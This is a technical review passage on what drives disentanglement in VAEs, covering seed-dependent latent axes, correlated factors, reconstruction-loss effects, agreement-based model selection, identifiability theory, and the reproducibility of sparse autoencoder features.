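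VAEs tend to align their latent axes with principal components. In *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021) argue that this alignment recovers the factors of variation in benchmarks because the factors happen to lie along those components. In a nonlinear VAE, the relevant components are local, meaning the main directions of variation among similar images, because the noise in a sampled code reaches only nearby codes. A faint pattern added to the images can therefore rotate the latent axes while adding little variance overall.

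A linear example shows that a small change to the data can make the latent dimensions mix the factors. Suppose two independent factors a and b, each with variance 1, produce two measurements, 1.1a and b. The principal components, and therefore the latent dimensions, match the factors. Adding a third measurement, 0.4(a + b), changes the latent dimensions to 0.88a + 0.48b and 0.88b − 0.48a, although it contributes only 13% of the total variance. The data have lost no information about the factors, because the first two measurements still give a and b exactly.

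To find such a pattern for images, Zietlow and colleagues used the variation between seeds. Some β-VAE runs on Shapes3D separated wall colour from viewing angle, while others mixed them, and the mixed runs did so in much the same way. In the plane of two latent dimensions, colour was the angle around the origin and viewing angle was the distance from it. Zietlow and colleagues then made the mixed solution more attractive:

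1. They took the runs with the highest and lowest mutual information gap (MIG) and froze their encoders, so every original image kept one disentangled and one entangled code.
2. Another network took an image's factor values and produced a faint pattern to add to the image. On a scale from 0 to 1, no pixel could change by more than 0.1 on dSprites or 0.175 on Shapes3D.
3. The two decoders learned to reconstruct the altered images from the frozen codes. The pattern network learned to make this easier from the entangled codes and harder from the disentangled ones.

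They then trained new models on the altered images, with ten seeds per setting and as many latent dimensions as factors. One control replaced the pattern with random noise of the same maximum size. The other was permutation contrastive learning (PCL), which is not a VAE and uses the order of images in a sequence to recover the factors. SlowVAE also uses this order, but is a VAE. The main comparison comprised 300 runs, with these MIG scores:

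| Method | dSprites, original | dSprites, altered | dSprites, noise | Shapes3D, original | Shapes3D, altered | Shapes3D, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.23 ± 0.08 | 0.07 ± 0.09 | 0.14 ± 0.07 | 0.60 ± 0.31 | 0.09 ± 0.14 | 0.66 ± 0.05 |
| FactorVAE | 0.27 ± 0.11 | 0.20 ± 0.12 | 0.16 ± 0.08 | 0.27 ± 0.18 | 0.07 ± 0.05 | 0.33 ± 0.20 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.25 ± 0.08 | 0.14 ± 0.10 | 0.20 ± 0.04 | 0.58 ± 0.20 | 0.24 ± 0.16 | 0.60 ± 0.11 |
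| SlowVAE | 0.39 ± 0.08 | 0.27 ± 0.08 | 0.37 ± 0.09 | 0.53 ± 0.19 | 0.13 ± 0.08 | 0.60 ± 0.10 |
| PCL | 0.21 ± 0.03 | 0.24 ± 0.07 | 0.24 ± 0.07 | 0.44 ± 0.06 | 0.47 ± 0.08 | 0.40 ± 0.07 |

On Shapes3D, the β-VAE's score fell almost to that of an ordinary autoencoder (0.06), which has no preferred axes. Random noise did not lower the VAEs' scores. PCL did about as well as before, so the factors were still recoverable.

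The dSprites results are less clear, because noise hurt FactorVAE more than the designed pattern did. Zietlow and colleagues explain that noise hides factors that change few pixels, such as rotation, which is also a problem with the Noisy-dSprites benchmark. The results also depend on the choice of score. On Shapes3D, the pattern lowered the β-VAE's DCI disentanglement from 0.73 to 0.43, but noise alone lowered it to 0.56. For the other three VAE methods, the pattern lowered this score much more than noise did.

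Retuning the regularisation weight mostly did not help. Large increases restored some of the MIG on Shapes3D, but only once some latent dimensions became inactive. Zietlow and colleagues excluded runs with fewer active dimensions than factors, because those models could not encode every factor in its own dimension.

Zietlow and colleagues used knowledge of the true factors to design the pattern to mislead a β-VAE. The experiment therefore shows that a small change can destroy the alignment, but they leave open how often natural data lack it. The pattern also lowered the scores of FactorVAE, β-TCVAE and SlowVAE, which suggests that these models depend on the data as the β-VAE does, despite their extra penalties.

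### Correlated factors

The factors in standard benchmarks are independent, which is rare in real data. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of foot length and height. People can imagine changing either one alone, but the two usually vary together in the photographs of people used to train a model.

Träuble and colleagues made one pair of factors dependent in each dataset and left the others independent. With both factors scaled to run from 0 to 1, they sampled training images with probability

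p(c₁, c₂) ∝ exp(−(c₁ − c₂)²/(2t²))

where a smaller t gives a stronger correlation. For factors with many evenly spaced values, t = 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7 correspond to correlation coefficients of about 0.77, 0.40 and 0.16. They trained the same six losses as Locatello and colleagues, with six weights and five seeds, for 180 runs per dataset and correlation strength and 2,880 runs in total. Runs on uncorrelated data served as the control.

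Under smoothness assumptions, a disentangled model with an independent prior provably cannot reach the best likelihood on data with correlated factors. If each latent dimension controls one factor and the dimensions are independent, the model generates rare combinations of factor values too often. Its average log-likelihood falls short of the best possible by at least the total correlation of the factors, which is about 0.45 nats per image for two normal factors with a correlation of 0.77.

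An entangled code avoids this cost. If both factors have mean 0 and variance 1, then

z₁ = 0.53(c₁ + c₂)
z₂ = 1.47(c₁ − c₂)

are uncorrelated and have variance 1, and they are independent if the factors are jointly normal. Träuble and colleagues typically saw this kind of code in traversals from strongly correlated Shapes3D data. One latent dimension changed object size and viewing angle together, along the main line of the correlation, and another changed them in opposite directions. Any rotation of z₁ and z₂ would fit the prior equally well, so the choice of these two directions probably reflects the VAE's preference for principal components.

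To measure the mixing, they computed how important each latent dimension is for predicting each factor. They linked a factor to a dimension if the importance exceeded a threshold, then lowered the threshold until the two factors were connected through shared dimensions. The threshold at that point is the pair's entanglement score, so a higher score means more mixing. The averages over 180 runs were:

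| Pair of factors | t = 0.2 | t = 0.4 | t = 0.7 | Uncorrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D: size and viewing angle | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Shapes3D: median of other pairs | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| dSprites: rotation and horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| dSprites: median of other pairs | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| MPI3D: two movements of the robotic arm | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
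| MPI3D: median of other pairs | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The effect is large on Shapes3D but small on dSprites and MPI3D, perhaps because the VAEs separated the factors of those datasets less well to begin with.

The usual disentanglement scores showed no clear trend as the correlation grew stronger. They average over all factors, so one badly mixed pair has little effect on them. When Träuble and colleagues computed the scores for the correlated pair alone, only DCI disentanglement clearly showed the mixing.

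The latent code mixed the two factors but kept the information about both. The Shapes3D model with the best DCI disentanglement could reconstruct combinations of size and angle that were practically absent from its training data, and their codes continued the pattern of the existing ones. Träuble and colleagues could therefore make a simple repair. Using a few images with known size and angle, they found the two latent dimensions that best predicted these factors and replaced them with the predictions of a linear regression. With 100 labelled images, the entanglement score fell from 0.38 to 0.17 at t = 0.2, and from 0.26 to 0.10 at t = 0.4. With 10,000, the score at t = 0.2 was only slightly lower, at 0.15.

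The repair can fail if the mixture involves more than two latent dimensions, or if a factor such as colour has no natural order. A small neural network trained on 1,000 labelled images reduced the score from 0.30 to 0.16 for object colour and size, but only from 0.25 to 0.20 for colour and viewing angle.

Träuble and colleagues also trained 1,380 models on pairs of images that differed in one unlabelled factor. Their method, Ada-GVAE, estimates which latent dimensions the two images share and averages the posteriors in those dimensions. Disentanglement was consistently much better and often perfect, whatever the strength of the correlation.

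Other researchers have tried to replace the independence requirement. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) shows that even full labels do not help if the codes must be independent, because accurate codes for correlated factors are correlated too. It proposes conditional independence instead. *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (2022) requires only that latent values can occur in all combinations, however rarely, which is similar to Simon and colleagues' condition for dependent factors. Adding this requirement to existing methods improved scores by more than 60% in relative terms on common benchmarks with correlated factors.

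*Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) instead trains a model so that parts of different codes can be combined into valid images. The model's DCI score on Shapes3D was 0.84 with independent factors and about 0.80 with one to three correlated pairs, over three seeds. Because these scores average over all factors, they could fail to show mixing within the correlated pairs, as happened in Träuble and colleagues' experiments.

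### Pixel distance and the XYSquares dataset

*Overlooked Implications of the Reconstruction Loss for VAE Disentanglement* (Michlo, Klein and James, 2022) explains disentanglement through reconstruction mistakes. In this account, the KL penalty makes the posteriors of different images overlap, and the decoder may then turn a code sampled for one image into another image. The size of this mistake is the reconstruction error between the two images, so training places images with a small error between them close together in the latent space.

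For pairs of dSprites images that differ in one factor, the mean squared error averages 0.058 for vertical position, 0.056 for horizontal position, 0.025 for size, 0.021 for shape and 0.017 for rotation. Burgess and colleagues had seen a VAE learn the factors in roughly this order as its capacity grew. Random pairs average 0.075, which Michlo and colleagues take as further evidence that the factors are directions that keep the error small. This is weak evidence, because random pairs usually differ in several factors, and larger changes to an image tend to produce larger errors in any coordinate system.

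The constructed dataset XYSquares is a better test. Each image has a red, a green and a blue square of 8×8 pixels on a black background of 64×64. Each square can take 8 horizontal and 8 vertical positions, spaced 8 pixels apart so that no two positions overlap. This gives six factors and 262,144 images. Moving a square turns off 64 colour values and turns on 64 others, so the squared error is always 128, however far and in whichever direction it moves. The pixel error therefore contains no information about which positions are neighbours or which share a row.

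Michlo and colleagues trained β-VAEs and Ada-GVAEs on XYSquares and four standard datasets, with eight values of β and two latent sizes, for 160 runs. Even the best MIG and DCI disentanglement scores on XYSquares were much lower than those on the other datasets. Ada-GVAE also scored poorly on XYSquares, although its training pairs contain information about the factors.

They then moved the grid positions closer together, keeping the factors and the number of images the same. If neighbouring positions are s pixels apart, moving a square k steps in one direction produces a squared error of

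16·min(sk, 8)

With a spacing of 7 pixels, the error is 112 between positions one step apart and 128 between positions further apart, so it only distinguishes neighbouring positions from more distant ones. With a spacing of 1 pixel, the error rises by 16 with every step. In another 160 runs, with five seeds per setting, the disentanglement scores improved as the spacing shrank.

Finally, they returned to the original XYSquares images and changed the reconstruction error to

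L(x, x̂) + 3,969·L(blur(x), blur(x̂))

where L is the mean squared error and the blur replaces each value with an average over 63×63 pixels. The blurred squares overlap even from opposite sides of the image, and the error between them grows with distance. In a comparison of 40 runs, split equally between the two reconstruction losses, the blurred term clearly raised both scores. The extra term also puts more weight on reconstruction, much like lowering β. This probably does not explain the improvement, since the earlier runs on XYSquares scored poorly even with β as low as 0.0003.

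Michlo and colleagues conclude that disentanglement is "largely accidental". Their experiments support the claim that factors are hard to recover when pixel error does not reflect them. But rotating the latent space does not change the distances between codes, so the diagonal posterior is still needed to explain why one latent axis follows one factor.

### Perceptual and adversarial losses

Many modern VAEs for photographs combine pixel error with other reconstruction losses. A perceptual loss compares features that a pretrained network extracts from the image and its reconstruction. An adversarial loss favours reconstructions that a second network classifies as real. In *How Neural Losses Shape VAE Latents*, Strano, Cerovaz and colleagues (2026) studied how these losses change how much information the code contains and how that information is distributed over the latent dimensions.

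Their theory starts from the fact that, if the feature network is sufficiently smooth, the perceptual error is at most a constant multiple of the pixel error. Any reconstruction that is accurate enough in pixels is then also accurate enough in features, once the error limit is rescaled by that constant. More codes are therefore acceptable under the perceptual loss, so the minimum information an acceptable code needs is the same or lower. A similar argument covers adversarial losses.

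This result concerns ideal codes, so Strano and colleagues also trained networks on faces (CelebA) and on varied photographs (Tiny ImageNet). A weight λ set the share of the perceptual or adversarial loss in the reconstruction term, from 0 (pixel error only) to 1. They rescaled the gradients so that λ changed the mix of losses but not their total strength. The KL term fell as λ rose for every combination of network, dataset and loss they tested, at each of five values of β from 0.1 to 5. Two models that differ only in their reconstruction loss can therefore encode different amounts of information at the same β.

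Testing whether the loss also changes where the information goes required keeping the total amount of information constant. An algorithm called GECO did this by raising β during training when the KL term was above a target and lowering it when the KL term was below. With targets of 20, 60, 100 and 140, models with different λ could be compared at the same KL term.

Unevenness here is the variance of ln s² across the latent dimensions, where s² is the posterior variance. It is zero if all the dimensions have the same posterior variance, and about 5.3 if half have a variance of 0.01 and the rest have a variance of 1. At every target, unevenness fell as λ rose, though only slightly at the target of 20, where the posteriors were already close to the prior.

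The water-filling formula explains how a reconstruction loss can have this effect. Suppose that noise in latent dimension i adds cᵢs² to the reconstruction error. The part of the loss that depends on s² is then

cᵢs² + (β/2)(s² − 1 − ln s²)

Setting its derivative with respect to s² to zero gives

s² = β/(β + 2cᵢ)

With β = 1, cᵢ values of 50, 0.5 and 0 give posterior variances of about 0.01, 0.5 and 1, so the code is most precise where errors add most to the reconstruction loss. For a linear decoder with weight w and noise variance σ², cᵢ is w²/(2σ²), and the formula reduces to the posterior variance in the linear collapse example.

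Strano and colleagues illustrated this using a linear model with 16 latent dimensions. They compared equal costs with costs that rose from 1 to 16, and chose β so that the posterior variances contributed about 17.25 to the KL term in both cases. The unevenness was 0 with equal costs and 0.65 with unequal costs.

Pixel error treats all pixels equally, yet it produced the most uneven posteriors in the trained networks. This is compatible with the formula because cᵢ also depends on how strongly latent dimension i changes the image. Strano and colleagues suggest that a few directions account for most of the variation in photographs, so pixel error concentrates information in those directions, while perceptual features ignore many pixel differences and make the values of cᵢ more even. This is plausible, but they could not calculate cᵢ for the trained networks, so the formula alone does not predict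 whether a change of error measure makes the posteriors more or less even.

These measurements describe the shape of the posterior, not disentanglement. An even posterior could make the latent axes less reliable, because the loss favours no particular axes when all dimensions have the same posterior variance, as in the linear VAE with equal variances. Perceptual losses might therefore make the axes depend more on the seed, but Strano and colleagues did not test this.

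### Where benchmark disentanglement comes from

The penalty only partly explains high benchmark scores. The noise it maintains in the code favors certain axes, but the data and the reconstruction error determine where those axes point. In standard benchmarks, the factors are independent and many change the pixels gradually and in different ways, so the favored axes often match the factors. Simon and colleagues likewise attribute the success of VAEs to datasets with well-separated factors, and their failures to more complex data, such as data with dependent factors.

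The contribution of each of these conditions is less certain. The largest measured drops were on Shapes3D, where scores started high, and both the added patterns and XYSquares were designed to make VAEs fail. Still, a high score on dSprites or Shapes3D is poor evidence that the same loss and weight will separate the factors in a scientific dataset.

The choice of units can also affect what the model learns from data other than images, because it changes how much each measurement's errors count towards the reconstruction error. In the earlier example, with measurements 2a + b and b, the latent dimensions were 0.85a + 0.53b and 0.85b − 0.53a. Recording the second measurement in units a third as large triples its values, and the latent dimensions become 0.29a + 0.96b and 0.96a − 0.29b. The first dimension now mostly follows b instead of a, although the objects and the information in the measurements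 are the same.

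## Whether retrained models agree, and whether agreement means correctness

Without labels, a scientist cannot use disentanglement scores to choose between runs, but can compare the runs with each other. If most runs learn the same latent dimensions, those dimensions do not depend on the seed, but retraining alone cannot show whether they match the true factors.

### Choosing a run by agreement

Duan, Matthey and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*, turned agreement into a way of choosing runs, called unsupervised disentanglement ranking (UDR). They assume that disentangled codes of the same dataset are all alike, while every entangled code is entangled in its own way. The first half of this assumption rests on the finding of Rolínek and colleagues that a VAE's loss favours particular axes. The method has four steps:

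1. Train every configuration with several seeds.
2. Pair each run with other runs of the same configuration.
3. For each pair, fill in a table R of how closely each latent dimension of one run matches each dimension of the other, and compute a score from it.
4. Take the median of a run's pairwise scores as its UDR score.

An entry R(a,b) can be the absolute rank correlation between dimension a of the first run and dimension b of the second, computed from the mean codes of the same images. A version that worked slightly better predicts each dimension of one run from all dimensions of the other and uses the sizes of the regression weights. The score for a pair is

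(1/(d₁ + d₂))·[Σ_b maxₐ R(a,b)²/Σₐ R(a,b) + Σₐ max_b R(a,b)²/Σ_b R(a,b)]

The outer sums include only informative dimensions, those with a KL term above 0.01 nats, and d₁ and d₂ are the numbers of such dimensions in the two runs. The score is 1 when every informative dimension perfectly matches one dimension in the other run and is unrelated to the rest. The order and sign of the dimensions do not affect the score.

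Suppose both runs encode the same two independent factors, but the second code is rotated by an angle θ of up to 45 degrees relative to the first. The entries of R are then roughly cos θ and sin θ, and the score is cos²θ/(cos θ + sin θ). It falls from 1 at 0 degrees to 0.84 at 10 degrees and 0.35 at 45 degrees. If the rotation were random, the median score would be 0.65, so with only two active dimensions a middling score is not evidence that the runs agree.

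Duan and colleagues tested UDR on 5,400 runs that Locatello and colleagues had released. The rank correlation between UDR and four supervised scores (the BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores, MIG and DCI disentanglement) averaged 0.54. It rose to 0.60 when they also compared runs across configurations. The supervised scores correlated with each other at 0.67 on average, so UDR predicts a supervised score almost as well as another supervised score does. The correlation with MIG alone ranged from 0.40 to 0.81, depending on the loss and the dataset.

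Most of the compute for this comparison goes into training. In a test with β-VAEs on dSprites, scores from comparing each run with five others had a correlation of 0.51 with the BetaVAE score, and comparing it with 45 others raised this to 0.61. Comparing with five others still requires six seeds per configuration, or 36 runs for a sweep of six loss weights.

UDR can also score good runs too low when they are rare, because a run's score is the median of its agreement with the other runs. If 20 of 50 seeds separate the factors, each good run agrees with only 19 of the other 49, so its median comes from a pair that disagrees. UDR can also score runs too high when they lose factors. Two runs that each keep only one dimension, for the same factor, get a perfect score of 1 when compared. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that models with only some of the factors often score higher than models with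 all of them.

### Combining runs instead of choosing one

*A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (Lang, Rahman and Liu, 2026) recommends training a VAE several times and combining the interpretations. Its method is meant for tables of measurements as well as images. For each input, the method varies one latent dimension in steps, decodes each step, and records the variance of every reconstructed measurement. Averaging these variances over inputs gives a table of how strongly each measurement responds to each latent dimension.

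Averaging the tables from different runs directly would be misleading, because the order of the latent dimensions is arbitrary. The first dimension might control blood pressure and the second body weight in one run, and the reverse in another. The average would then suggest that both dimensions control both measurements. Lang and colleagues therefore first align the dimensions across runs, using what they call a greedy alignment strategy. They don't need to align the signs, because flipping an axis doesn't change a variance.

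Greedy matching, which takes the best available pair at each step, does not always give the best overall match. If dimension A of one run has similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 to dimensions 1 and 2 of another, and dimension B has similarities of 0.8 and 0.1, greedy matching pairs A with 1 and B with 2, for a total of 1.0. Pairing A with 2 and B with 1 gives 1.6. The Hungarian algorithm, which several of the comparisons below use, always finds the matching with the highest total.

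Averaging aligned runs makes an interpretation less dependent on one seed, but it can hide a minority of runs with different results. It also cannot correct an error that all the runs share. The table comes from the decoder, so, like latent traversals, it does not show what determines the encoder's values.

### Agreement on the wrong axes

Retrained models can agree perfectly even when none of them recovers the true factors. In the earlier linear example with measurements 2a + b and b, every well-trained linear VAE learns the same two mixtures of the factors a and b, up to order and sign, so any two such runs have a UDR score of 1. The theory behind UDR predicts this, because a VAE converges to the same principal components whether or not they are the factors.

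Nonlinear models can share errors too. The models that Träuble and colleagues trained on strongly correlated factors typically mixed those factors in the same way as one another, and so did Zietlow and colleagues' entangled runs on Shapes3D. This contradicts the idea that every entangled code is different.

Duan and colleagues limit their claim to "non-adversarial" datasets. They also count a code as disentangled if it recovers any plausible set of factors, so a code for colour may use either red, green and blue or hue and saturation. That is reasonable for colour, but it means a scientist cannot tell from a high UDR score which quantities the model has found. The correlations they report between UDR and supervised scores do not address this problem, because they come from dSprites and Shapes3D, where the directions VAEs usually learn tend to match the labelled factors.

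### Statistical and structural identifiability

*Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) defines the two properties exactly. Both definitions depend on an allowed error ε and a class H of transformations to ignore, such as reorderings and sign flips, rotations, or all invertible linear maps.

A model is statistically identifiable up to H, within ε, if for any two encoders f and f′ that minimise the expected loss there is a transformation h in H such that

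‖f(x) − h(f′(x))‖ ≤ ε for almost every input x

It is structurally identifiable if every such encoder matches the true factors u(x) in the same sense:

‖h(f(x)) − u(x)‖ ≤ ε for almost every input x

If H contains only reorderings, sign flips and rotations, two codes that are both within ε of the truth are within 2ε of each other after the best matching. So if two runs differ by more than 2ε after that matching, at least one is more than ε from the truth. The linear VAE shows that runs can also agree without being close to the truth.

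Whether a representation counts as identifiable can depend on the choice of H. The linear VAE's codes do not match a and b up to order and sign, but they do up to an invertible linear map, because one can calculate both factors from the two codes. A claim of identifiability therefore means little unless it states H.

The definitions also assume perfect training on unlimited data. Real runs may stop at different local optima, like the runs in Kalinin's model that keep a rare class merged with a common one. Such runs can disagree even when the model is identifiable.

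### How a decoder that preserves distances fixes the code

Two models with identical outputs can have different internal representations. Sevetlidis (2026) shows this in *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* by adding any extra quantity to a classifier's representation. If the final layers don't use that quantity, the representation contains different information but every prediction stays the same.

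Nelson and colleagues rule out such cases by limiting how much the decoder distorts distances. Their argument is easiest to follow for two autoencoders that give the same reconstruction for every input and whose decoders preserve distances exactly:

1. In each model, the distance between two codes equals the distance between their reconstructions, measured along the surface that the reconstructions form.
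2. The reconstructions are the same in both models, so the distance between the codes of any two inputs is also the same.
3. A map that preserves all distances can only rotate, reflect or shift the codes.

Real decoders distort distances somewhat. If the decoder stretches or shrinks small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, the codes agree up to such a map with an error of at most

ε = c·√(2L + L²)·Δ

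where Δ reflects the size of the latent space and c depends on its number of dimensions. The square root is already 0.14 for a distortion of 1%, and 0.46 for 10%, so the guarantee is weak unless the distortion is tiny.

To test the prediction, Nelson and colleagues trained pairs of autoencoders with two latent dimensions on handwritten digits. They varied the activation function to control how much the decoders could distort distances. Codes from retrained models agreed more closely when the distortion was smaller, even where reconstructions were poor. Agreement therefore did not show that a model had captured the images well.

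The theorem applies less easily to VAEs. The KL term pulls the spread of codes in every active dimension towards 1, so the decoder has to stretch some dimensions more than others. In the linear example with variances 4 and 1 and σ² = 0.1, the decoder multiplies distances by √3.9 ≈ 1.97 along one axis and √0.9 ≈ 0.95 along the other. A plain autoencoder has no prior to constrain the scale of its codes, and weight decay (a penalty on large network weights) helps to limit distortion. The diagonal posterior better explains agreement between VAEs.

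### What independent component analysis adds

Codes that agree only up to rotation still have no meaningful axes. Independent component analysis (ICA) can choose the axes after training. It usually starts by rescaling the codes so that their covariance matrix is the identity, which leaves only a rotation undecided. It then searches for the rotation that makes the individual coordinates as far from a normal distribution as possible. This works because a mixture of independent variables is generally closer to normal than the variables themselves.

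If two codes differ only by a rotation, ICA brings both to the same axes, up to order and sign. Nelson and colleagues prove that small differences between the codes remain small after ICA. This agreement requires only that ICA have a clear best rotation. The theorem guarantees that the axes are the true factors only under much stronger assumptions: the factors are independent and not normally distributed, the process that generates the data nearly preserves distances, and the model reconstructs its inputs perfectly.

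*DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) points out that ICA cannot help with normally distributed codes, because rotating them does not change their distribution. VAEs and Wasserstein autoencoders usually have a normal prior, and the better their codes match it, the less information ICA can use.

Zheng and colleagues propose identifying the correct rotation from which measurements each latent variable affects, instead of from the variables' distribution. They assume that no two variables affect the same set of measurements. If one variable affects measurements 1 and 2 and another affects 2 and 3, rotating them generally produces two variables that each affect all three. The correct rotation is then the one with the fewest dependencies between variables and measurements.

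Their proof also requires that no fixed combination of the effects on a measurement cancels out. This excludes linear mixtures, for which a different set of variables can have as few dependencies as the true factors. Suppose the measurements are 2a + b and b. The true factors have three dependencies, since a affects one measurement and b affects both. If we replace them with one variable proportional to 2a + b and a second independent of it, there are still three, since the first measurement depends on one variable and the second depends on both.

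### Tests on pretrained models and benchmarks

Nelson and colleagues compared pairs of existing models with the same design and training data. Two of the pairs were masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden parts of their inputs, and one of these pairs consisted of models of different sizes. The figures are average distances between the two codes for the same input, relative to the largest distance in the latent space:

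| Pair of models | Order and sign only | After ICA | Best rotation | Best linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M (language model) | 0.219 | 0.202 | 0.150 | 0.131 |
| Masked autoencoders, first pair | 0.197 | 0.145 | 0.109 | 0.036 |
| Masked autoencoders, second pair | 0.218 | 0.175 | 0.104 | 0.048 |
| ResNet-18 (image classifier) | 0.382 | 0.312 | 0.206 | 0.175 |

The last two columns use a transformation fitted to both sets of codes, while ICA uses each model's codes separately. ICA closed between 25% and 59% of the gap between matching individual dimensions and using the best rotation, so most of the individual axes probably still differed noticeably. For the masked autoencoders, a general linear map fitted much better than a rotation, which suggests that the decoders do not preserve distances very well. However, a linear map also has more freedom to fit, and the researchers measured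 the errors on the same data they used for fitting.

The test against known factors used the benchmark of Hsu and colleagues. Nelson and colleagues trained plain autoencoders, varied only the weight decay, and applied ICA to the codes. Their scores for modularity (InfoM) were:

| Model | Shapes3D | MPI3D | Falcor3D | Isaac3D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
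| Autoencoder with ICA | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| β-VAE | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.58 |

The autoencoder with ICA beat β-VAE by 0.06 on average, but nearly all of this lead came from Shapes3D. On Isaac3D, the autoencoder's standard error over three runs was 0.17, much larger than its lead there. Its codes were also less compact, with an average InfoC of 0.40 against 0.55. Some models with discrete codes had higher modularity.

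The result still shows that a model can separate factors without a KL penalty or noise in the code. It is weaker evidence of what a scientist could achieve without labels, because the researchers used labels to select the models, as Hsu and colleagues had done for the baselines. The benchmark's factors are also independent and not normally distributed, which suits ICA.

Nelson and colleagues also applied ICA to a masked autoencoder trained on microscope images of cells. They then trained classifiers to detect whether a particular gene had been disrupted, and tested them on plates of cells not used in training. For all six genes, the classifiers did better with ICA axes than with randomly rotated ones. The gain over rescaling alone was small, between 0.004 and 0.025 in the probability of ranking an image of an altered cell above one of an unaltered cell. The ICA axes are therefore somewhat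 more useful for this task, but this does not show what any single axis represents.

### What auxiliary labels add

Another way to fix the axes is to give the model more information about each input. Sevetlidis notes that proofs of identifiability typically rely on labels, other auxiliary variables, temporal structure or restrictions on how the data arise. Ilyes Khemakhem and colleagues proved the best-known result of this kind for VAEs in 2020. In their identifiable VAE (iVAE), the prior depends on an observed variable u, such as a class, a time or an experimental condition. The latent dimensions are independent for each value of u, but their distributions change with u.

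Two latent dimensions might both have variance 1 in one group of samples, but variances of 4 and 1 in a second group. Rotating them by 45 degrees is undetectable in the first group. In the second, it gives them a correlation of 0.6, which contradicts the assumption that the dimensions are independent within each group. If both variances were 4 in the second group, the rotation would be undetectable there too.

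The full theorem covers nonlinear decoders but requires more variation in u. For n normally distributed latent dimensions whose means and variances both depend on u, there must be at least 2n + 1 values of u with sufficiently different effects on those means and variances. The model then recovers each latent dimension, though the dimensions may be in a different order and each may be rescaled separately, possibly nonlinearly.

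The labels do not have to name the factors, which makes the method attractive for experiments with many conditions. But the true factors must be independent within each condition, and agreement between retrained models does not show that they are. For example, the theorem does not apply if a disease affects two cellular processes that also influence each other among patients with the same diagnosis.

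### The same test on sparse autoencoders

Researchers have run larger tests of agreement on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which they use to interpret language models. An SAE reconstructs a language model's internal activations from a long list of directions, called features, only a few of which are active at a time. SAEs are not VAEs, because they have no prior and no noise in their code, but the same question arises because their users also assign meanings to features that an unsupervised model has found.

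Most of the comparisons count two features as a match if the cosine of the angle between their directions is at least 0.7. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04, so chance matches are practically impossible. The standard is still loose, because matched features can point up to about 46 degrees apart.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that two SAEs trained on the language model Pythia-160M shared only 42% of their features. For the larger model Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, were more optimistic and reported an agreement of 0.80. Two newer studies are Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, who trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, and Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding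 Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, who used three seeds on the small model Pythia-70m. The studies measured agreement differently:

| Study | Features per SAE | Measure of agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose, Pythia-160M | 32,768 | same partner by encoder and decoder, both cosines at least 0.7 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose, Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | as above | 30% |
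| Song and colleagues, Pythia-160M | 16,384 | average cosine of matched decoder directions | 0.80 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues, GPT-2 | 16,384 | decoder match in at least 95% of the other runs | 52% |
| Lim and colleagues, Pythia-70m | 8,192 | decoder match in both other runs | 64% |

The 0.80 is an average cosine similarity, not a share of features. It would be the same if every pair had a cosine of 0.8, or if three quarters of the pairs were identical and the rest had a cosine of 0.2. The 52% understates the agreement between two runs because it counts only features that reappear in nearly all runs. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, which is the figure to compare with the 42%. The remaining difference could come from the language model, the stricter rule of Paulo and Belrose, who also compared encoders, or the number of features, since they found less agreement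 in SAEs with more features.

The studies have conflicting results on which type of SAE is more consistent. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest activations for each input and sets the others to zero, while a standard (ReLU) SAE is trained with a penalty on the sum of its activations. Paulo and Belrose found that standard SAEs agreed more. Gerasimov and colleagues also found this, with 81% of features stable in a standard SAE and 52% in a TopK SAE with about as many active features. But the standard SAE explained less of the variance in the activations, 83% compared with 89% for TopK.

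Song and colleagues instead found TopK SAEs to be among the most consistent. They had tuned each type of SAE for the highest agreement between runs. Their measure also averages over all features, and their standard SAE had more features that were rarely active and matched poorly. Rankings of SAE types by consistency therefore depend on the tuning, the measure and the reconstruction error, as rankings of VAE losses do.

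The number of active features, k, also affects stability within one type. In Lim and colleagues' experiments, the stable share was 64% at k = 64, 56% at k = 128 and 3% at k = 256. At k = 256, only 21% of the features were active often enough to analyse, and about 16% of those were stable. The activations had only 512 dimensions, so a code with 256 active features is hardly sparse, and sparsity can do little to determine the feature directions.

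Runs can disagree even when they have found the same information. Gerasimov and colleagues showed that sparse autoencoder (SAE) features that rarely reappear across runs still lie in a subspace that does reappear, so different runs may find different axes within the same subspace. They reproduced this with artificial data containing 80 features in general directions and 20 features confined to one plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but a typical feature from the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing. This resembles the free rotation in a linear VAE with equal variances.

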